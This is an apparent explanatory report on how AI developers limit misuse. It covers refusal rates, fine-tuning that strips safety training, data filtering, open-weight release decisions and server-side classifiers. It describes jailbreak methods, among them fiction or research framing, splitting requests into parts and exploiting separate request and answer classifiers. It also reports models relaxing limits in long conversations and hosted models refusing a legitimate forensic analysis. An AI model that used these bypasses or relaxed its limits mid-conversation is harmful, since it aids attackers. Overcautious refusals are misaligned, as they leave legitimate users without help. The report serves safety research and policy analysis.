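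Some of the failures are debatable. Anthropic grades strictly, and most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted this as a failure, although many drug charities would give the same advice.

Refusals are less reliable in long conversations. Anthropic had another model play users who pursued a goal over many messages, and graded each conversation as a whole. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of conversations without the system prompt and 94% with it. Human reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

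Refusals are also less reliable when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious programming tasks, such as writing malware, and ran each ten times without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 only 83.6%. In a separate test, in which the models operated a computer, Opus 5 refused more of the malicious tasks than Mythos 5.1 did, 93.75% compared with 85.71%. This reversal suggests that a model's tendency to refuse varies with the kind of task and isn't a single setting inside the model.

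A developer can usually make a model refuse fewer legitimate requests by accepting that it will comply with more malicious ones, or the reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often. Developers can accept the weaker refusals more easily in a hosted model, because classifiers on the server can still block a request.

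These rates apply mostly to people who ask for something harmful and give up, or who follow a script. They provide little evidence about an attacker who studies a particular model for weeks.

### Getting past a refusal

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) name two ways to bypass this kind of training. One is to find a prompt that the training did not prepare the model for, and the other is to fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses.

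Prompts that get past a model's refusals often hide the purpose of the request. A user may present it as fiction, history or research, or split it into parts that each look innocent. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more open to such framings than Mythos 5, and slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called it an academic exercise. But when a tester asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model wrote the scene without the caller's script, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. In another test it kept refusing to produce a list of invented political supporters, but described how to make one while explaining its refusal.

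A developer can train a model to resist each trick once it is known. But people can phrase a request in endless ways, so the training can only cover a sample of them. Training the model to refuse more requests framed as fiction or research also makes it less useful to novelists and researchers.

Fine-tuning is more thorough. It uses the same process that created the refusals, but with examples in which the model complies. *Self-Destructing Models* mentions an early case in which somebody trained GPT-J, an open-weight model, on mostly toxic posts from the message board 4chan and had it post there.

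Removing refusals has cost very little for years. In 2024, Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under 20 cents. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, their attack also worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards, and that existing defences against this were inadequate.

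Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless fine-tuning had this effect. A clinic that trains a model on its medical notes may therefore end up with one that refuses less.

Some open-weight models barely need their safeguards removed. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST, to which CAISI belongs, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out attacks. Its limited ability gave more protection than its refusals. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

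That protection shrinks as open-weight models improve. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before people can get today's best hacking abilities without the closed models' safeguards.

### Training a model to resist tampering

If fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, a developer might try to make the model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Henderson and colleagues proposed this in 2023. They wanted misusing a published model to take so much work that an attacker would do better to train a new one from scratch, while the model remained easy to adapt for everything else.

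Their method simulates the attack during training. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task as an attacker would, and measures how well the copy has learned it. The developer then changes the original so that the same attack would work less well, and keeps training it on the permitted tasks. After many repetitions of these steps, the original should be a bad starting point for learning the harmful task.

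They tried it on a small language model of an older type. The harmful task was to infer a person's gender from a text, and the permitted task was to infer their profession. The method largely blocked the harmful task without damaging the permitted one. A simpler method, which only trained the model to hide the information, hardly made the harmful task harder for an attacker.

The result has not carried over well to large models. O'Brien and colleagues report that two research groups later tested TAR, a method built on a similar idea. Both found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent, and damaged abilities it was meant to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues also write that attackers could generally undo the existing methods within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. One likely reason is that the developer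 can train the model against only certain attacks, and an attacker can choose others.

### Leaving the knowledge out

An attacker cannot uncover knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested how much protection this gives. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they filtered the training data to remove texts that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

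The filter had two stages, because reading hundreds of millions of documents carefully would take too much computing. A simple program first searched each document for words on a blocklist. About 91% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. A small language model then checked whether the rest actually dealt with dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

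They also built a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training, surely including many harmless ones.

They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model did not see the choices side by side, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of general knowledge.

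The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning on the kind of text the filter had removed as models with the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on this text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of words), roughly the length of a few thousand books.

One of those added safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. It did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, but it soon stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on plain Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on what the filtered models knew about dangerous biology.

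### What the filter cost an attacker

The longest attack, at ten thousand steps, took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, at a rental cost of perhaps $100. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting the training text. The researchers who made the biology questions and accompanying documents spent over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

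An attacker can remove a model's refusals with only a few examples of it complying, but restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data requires documents that contain it. Filtering therefore works best against people who know little biology, who are also the people a model would help most. A government laboratory could assemble the documents, but it needs the model least.

Data filtering fails when the attacker supplies the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of scientific papers. Filtered models did well on these questions when they could read the summary containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But when they fine-tuned a model and also gave it the summary, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

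O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That is a fair point about a question that one paragraph answers, but it is less reassuring for a task that requires fifty papers and someone to explain how they fit together, because a capable model with a search tool could do much of that work.

The finding of "no loss" is also limited to the biology that the researchers tested. They checked the filtered models' knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with what they had removed. A good score therefore doesn't show that such a model would be useful for studying vaccines. The models were small and had no training as assistants, so the experiment cannot show how well filtering works for the largest models.

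Filtering also cannot replace refusals. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on facts than on habits. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a filter can catch most of them, but being rude or obliging takes no special knowledge. They also tried teaching a model false biology instead of leaving the subject out, which brought no clear benefit and sometimes raised its scores on the dangerous questions.

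### Moonshot's filtered hacking model

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at attacking software as this training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the improvement to texts about security in the general training data and security exercises among the tasks on which the model practised. Moonshot removed both for the version whose weights it planned to publish, and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

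It then tested versions with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
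|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Leaving out the security data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points, and the omission reduced that gain by less than 10 points, or about a sixth. A published model that can exploit four out of five flaws is still a serious tool for an attacker.

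DeepSeek's rival model further reduces the filter's benefit. If Moonshot had released the unfiltered version, attackers could have downloaded a model that solved 90.5% of the tasks. They can still use DeepSeek's, which solves 85.7%, so the filter lowered the best score among these open models by about 5 points rather than 9.5.

Filtering probably did less here than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so Kimi K3 retained whatever it had already learned about security. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can read a large program and find out why it crashes has most of the skills it needs to write an exploit, and Moonshot wanted its customers to have a model that could debug like this. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

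A similar choice seems to have worked better for Anthropic. The company reported that Opus 5 had improved at finding software flaws but was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this gap partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid the relevant training. If that is right, a developer can to some degree train a model to find flaws, the skill defenders need most, without making it as good at exploiting them, which is what attackers need most.

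Moonshot argues that its release gave attackers no new capabilities, because closed models that had been public for at least three months were better at the same tasks. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as people checking old programs that no security expert has ever looked at. The second argument is sound, but the first is weaker because the developers of those closed models use classifiers and can shut users' accounts, and an attacker with Moonshot's weights faces neither safeguard.

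All four scores come from Moonshot's own test. Once the weights were public, outsiders could measure the released model, but they cannot measure the version that Moonshot kept, so they have to take the company's word for the size of the reduction. Maier nevertheless thinks that other developers could be asked for the same comparison, and they should be, because a promise to filter dangerous data does not show how much difference the filtering makes.

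### The same problem as the Clipper chip

The Clipper chip enforced a government rule from inside a telephone owned by the person the rule was meant to restrain. A refusal trained into an open-weight model is also in the possession of the person it is meant to restrain, but it has less protection. The chip was built to resist being opened and read or altered, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can read and change any of them.

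Without opening the chip, Matt Blaze gave it false LEAFs that passed its test. A jailbreak is similar, because it leaves the model unchanged and finds an input that the model wrongly accepts. His attack has no equivalent of fine-tuning, which would be like rewriting the chip so that it no longer required a LEAF, and then copying the new chip for free. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and post the result, and criminals who could not have done it themselves can download it.

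The Clipper chip also relied on the receiving chip to check the LEAF, whereas no second device checks a model that someone runs at home.

A filtered model is closer to a 40-bit export cipher than to Clipper, because the developer ships a weaker product to everyone instead of locking anything. The virologist and the security tester lose the same abilities as the attacker. An engineer can calculate a cipher's protection exactly from its key length, but nobody has a comparable rule for how much harder an attacker's work becomes with each document removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues leave that question to later research.

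## Publishing or withholding model weights

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can correct a faulty refusal for every user within a day. It permanently loses this ability if it publishes the weights, so it has to decide whether to publish based on what it knows about the model at the time.

### What publication changes

The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Most people will, since new versions usually work better, but somebody exploiting the fault will keep the old file. The developer also no longer sees users' requests, so it cannot notice that a group is writing ransomware, close their accounts or learn from their methods. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that publishing a model with strong hacking abilities creates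 a persistent and irreversible risk.

Tests before release cannot settle how dangerous a model will be later, because people will find better ways to fine-tune it and connect it to new tools. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, although lawful users bear much of the burden of waiting.

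Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital's records need not leave the building. The supplier cannot change their copy or switch it off. Researchers can examine the model's inner workings, which AISI needs to do for some of its safety research. Open-weight models are also cheap, which benefits attackers as much as anybody else. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

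Open weights also make people less dependent on foreign suppliers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024) applies a similar argument to the Pentagon. If the armed forces build a system on a closed model, other companies will struggle to maintain it, because the developer is unlikely to give them the weights. With an open-weight model, several companies could compete for the work.

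In July 2026 an open-weight model helped the hosting site Hugging Face investigate a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recounts that the company wanted to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the operators of the hosted models could have avoided the problem by giving approved investigators special access.

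### GPT-2 and Llama

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it for fake news and spam. It published successively larger versions while watching for misuse, and released the largest 264 days after the announcement. By then two graduate students had already trained and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of donated computing. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release let OpenAI check for misuse before releasing each larger version, but GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm, in which case the delay prevented very little.

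Meta tried to choose its users instead. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its Llama model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

Meta gave every approved researcher a complete copy of the weights, so one careless recipient could defeat its vetting. Approved users of a hosted model have no copy to pass on, and the operator can end their access after a breach.

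### The marginal-risk test

The harm a release does depends on what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test of marginal risk. The assessor specifies a threat, estimates how serious it already is without open models and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain.

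An open-weight model can write good phishing e-mails, which trick people into revealing passwords, but criminals could already write them or pay someone else to. Mail filters and browser warnings stop many of these e-mails regardless of who wrote them. Getting a model to write a convincing phishing e-mail therefore does not show that releasing the model will increase fraud. A researcher would also need evidence that criminals had been held back by the difficulty of writing the e-mails. Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse and found the research insufficient to estimate the marginal risk.

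The result also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. Another open-weight model is a fairer comparison than a hosted model of equal ability, because an attacker can download either open-weight model, while the hosted model's operator can still intervene.

OpenAI used a form of this test before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers, acting as attackers, trained the model to stop refusing requests and then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. In both fields they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, it practised "capture the flag" exercises, in which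 a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The resulting models were less capable than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what an attacker could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing.

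This is a much better test than asking the unmodified model dangerous questions, because a serious attacker would also fine-tune it. The comparison with o3 shows that the model fell short of an absolute level of danger, and the comparison with open-weight models shows that it added little to what was already available. But OpenAI set that level itself, and its researchers could try only the methods they knew in 2025.

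In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the American president, reached a similar position. It recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights but collect evidence in case restrictions became justified. The agency made this recommendation without finding that open models were safe. Dahlgren quotes its view that "extrapolation based on current capabilities and limitations is too difficult" to say whether the risks outweigh the benefits.

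The agency had written its report under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models. According to Mozilla, Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026. American policy therefore still favours publication, although the government has used export licences for AI models since June 2026.

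### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic has never published the weights of its Claude models, but this time it also withheld the hosted model from the public and gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to general customers.

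By early September Zhipu AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites a comparison in which the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in describing the model as dangerous, but US government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities.

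Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders a head start of about five months over attackers who rely on open-weight models. The 10,000 vulnerabilities are evidence that defenders used it, but a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone fixes the program and users install the fix. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported on an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser. Publishing a fix can thus reveal the flaw to attackers before users are protected.

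Blanco reports that more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which tools an attacker used.

### How far open-weight models trail

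The lag between closed and open-weight models sets a rough limit on how long withholding weights can keep an ability from people who cannot build or steal a model. To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and compare their release dates.

AISI compared open-weight and closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, later found a similar gap for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a general index of ability.

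*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By that index, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo.

| Source | Models and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
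| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 177 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The figures also start from the day a closed model became available to the public, so they exclude the time developers used it internally.

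A model that is only slightly behind in general ability can be far behind in a dangerous skill. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% in the British and American government tests of hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

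These measurements suggest that withholding a new hacking ability currently delays an attacker who waits for an open-weight model by roughly four to seven months. The next gap could be longer. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will soon match the unusually large advances of April 2026, although GLM-5.3 has since come close to one of them.

### What a delay is worth

A few months can be worth a lot or very little, depending on what attackers and defenders would have done with the model. As a first approximation:

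net gain from withholding = monthly harm avoided × months of delay − defensive benefit lost

Suppose that each month, attackers with the published model would do 10 units of extra harm and defenders with it would prevent 6, and that an equally good open-weight model will appear in four months. Withholding avoids 10 × 4 = 40 units of harm and loses 6 × 4 = 24 units of protection, for a net gain of 16. If the monthly amounts stay the same, a longer delay before the other model appears increases the net gain or loss from withholding, but doesn't change whether withholding is the better choice.

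The answer can change when some attackers have other ways to get the ability. Suppose that well-equipped groups would cause 6 of the 10 units of monthly harm, and that they can steal or build a substitute within a month. Withholding then avoids only 6 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 22 units of harm. It still gives up 24 units of protection, so it does slightly more harm than good.

Vetted access can reverse this result. If approved defenders can use the hosted model, and withholding the weights therefore reduces protection by only 2 units a month, the loss falls to 8 and the net gain is 14. The defenders' repairs also outlast the delay. If they prevent another 2 units of harm a month for the following year, they add 24 units, more than the gain from the delay itself. This reasoning best supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so the case for that decision depends on how quickly people installed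 the repairs.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey builds a more detailed model of the same problem. It has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes when a developer withholds a model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are many separate organisations, often with little money. A developer that already has a dangerous model chooses one of four policies:

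- keep the model hosted and control who uses it;
- give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later;
- publish the weights at once, with safeguards;
- publish them at once with few restrictions.

In the mathematical model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 per year for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. After one year of withholding, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. Publishing the weights at that point would add more to the defenders' abilities than to the sophisticated attackers', if the AI model is equally useful to both.

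Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes for the weights, so publication gives them almost the full ability. Withholding the weights may therefore protect people well against amateurs but put them at a disadvantage against professionals. Commey's central result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Whether publication is better overall also depends on how much harm amateurs do, how much defenders achieve, and how heavily one penalizes an irreversible release.

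The model also gives the chance that early access achieves its purpose, meaning that a selected defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public:

chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. With Commey's value of 2.5 for μ, defenders need about five months on average. A one-year period then succeeds 70% of the time. If attackers needed only four months on average (λ = 3), it would succeed 45% of the time, and lengthening it would barely help. To improve the odds, the developer would have to help defenders install repairs faster.

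With all of Commey's illustrative values, early access followed by publication is best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. The best early-access period is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%.

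These shares depend on the range of inputs Commey allowed and are not probabilities. With a wider range, the share for permanent control rose to 32.3%, and with a narrower range it fell to 7.7%. The shares also depend heavily on the assumed benefits of openness, which no one has measured. Permanent control was best in 31.5% of the combinations when those benefits were small and in 6.5% when they were large.

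Two of Commey's assumptions probably favour immediate publication with safeguards too much. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them. But once somebody has posted a copy without refusals, an amateur can use it without any skill in removing safeguards. Commey's model also treats the groups' searches for substitutes as independent, whereas a release such as GLM-5.3 gives attackers and defenders the same substitute on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, sophisticated attackers have less of an advantage during the delay than they do in the model.

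Commey acknowledges these limits and uses the model mainly to show what a developer should measure. Nobody has measured how long serious attackers need to find a substitute, or how many people would attack only if the weights were public. A developer that withholds weights for safety should at least say which attackers it expects to delay and what defenders will do in the meantime, especially since withholding also protects its revenue.

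### How withheld abilities spread

Anyone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Transferring them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about six hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take 26 days, giving staff much longer to notice it. A spy agency that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so theft mainly helps the most capable attackers, while a leak like Llama's helps everyone.

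A developer can distill somebody else's hosted model without breaking in, by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500. They then spent less than $100 fine-tuning the smallest version of Llama on those examples. The resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model in a small test.

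*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on a proprietary model's answers picked up its style much better than its knowledge. This kind of training, called distillation, works better when the answers include step-by-step reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model this way into six smaller models that were good at reasoning. Developers of closed models therefore often hide the full reasoning and look for accounts that send suspiciously many questions.

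Refusals only partly protect a hosted model against distillation. If the model declines to write exploits, its answers contain no exploits to train on, but another model can still learn to program from its other answers. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, without specific training. A copy that learns to program well may therefore gain some of that skill too. Distillation also requires a capable model to start from, so it shortens the work of a company that already builds models but does little for an ordinary criminal until that company publishes the resulting model.

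A competitor can also develop the same ability independently. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it showed other developers that a model could do this kind of work. No safeguard on Claude could have stopped Zhipu from training its own model on its own chips.

One programmer could write a strong encryption program like PGP at home from published research, so the government could not have prevented this by watching a few companies. Few organisations can afford to build a leading AI model, so governments have only a small number of developers to persuade or regulate before a release. But if even one developer publishes its weights, copies spread as PGP did.

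Kimi K3 is harder to run than PGP. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for it, so most users have to rent computing power from a company that could refuse them. Smaller models don't have this limit. The smaller version of gpt-oss, for example, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

AI models also go out of date faster than encryption programs. An encryption program with long enough keys can protect messages for decades, so keeping one from foreigners for six months would have had little lasting effect. An exploit-writing model is most dangerous while the flaws it can find are unrepaired. Withholding it for six months can do lasting good if defenders repair those flaws before its release.

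## Filters, monitoring and vetted access on the developer's servers

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards that users cannot remove. These act before, during and after each answer.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, to help break into a company's network. From the design that Anthropic describes, the request goes through roughly these steps:

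1. The service looks up the account. Most customers get all the filters, but an approved security company may have some of them switched off.
2. As the model processes the request, a probe gives it a danger score. The probe is a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal calculations instead of the text.
3. If the score is high, a second classifier, itself a language model, reads the exchange. The two scores together determine whether the system blocks it.
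4. If the request passes, the model starts to answer. The checks continue, so the system can still stop the answer partway.
5. If the system blocks the exchange, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and a notice tells the customer. This happens automatically in Anthropic's own apps. Programs that call Fable 5 directly get no substitute answer by default.
6. Anthropic keeps the request and the answer for 30 days. It searches these records for patterns of misuse and can close the account.

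The stored records can help expose an attacker who divides a job into pieces that each look harmless and spreads them over several days. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time will miss the pattern, but an analyst with a month of records may notice it. The developer can then close the account, which stops the attacker until they open another one or go elsewhere.

### How well the filters work

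Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of Anthropic's design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list permitted explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote example questions and answers for each item. The researchers translated, reworded and disguised these examples and trained two classifiers on them. One read the request, and the other rescored the answer after every word or part of a word. When a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and generate new examples.

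Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The targets were ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,700 hours, with a possible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

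A second version was far more practical. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (about 19 in a sample of 5,000) and using 23.7% more computing power. The paid testers never attacked this version, so the 2025 study's best evidence of security comes from a different system than its evidence of practicality.

The study also shows how much classifiers add to trained refusals. On a sample of the testers' prompts, an unprotected model gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%, a classifier on the request to 2%, and classifiers on both request and answer to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because testers often reworded a question until it no longer asked for anything very dangerous.

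Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success helps an attacker little, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each of ten necessary steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This reasoning applies to a beginner who depends on the model for everything, but a trained chemist could fill in the missing steps.

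*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers later exploited the separation between the classifier that read requests and the one that read answers. Some hid a request among harmless material, and others got the model to answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request and the answer together, which worked better but needed 50% more computing.

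Two changes then reduced the computation the system needed. First, a small classifier screened every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4. Second, a probe replaced the small classifier, which cut computation by a further factor of about eight. The probe reads calculations the model has already done, so it adds almost none of its own. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, for a mid-sized open-weight model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

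The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing needed, old design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
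| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

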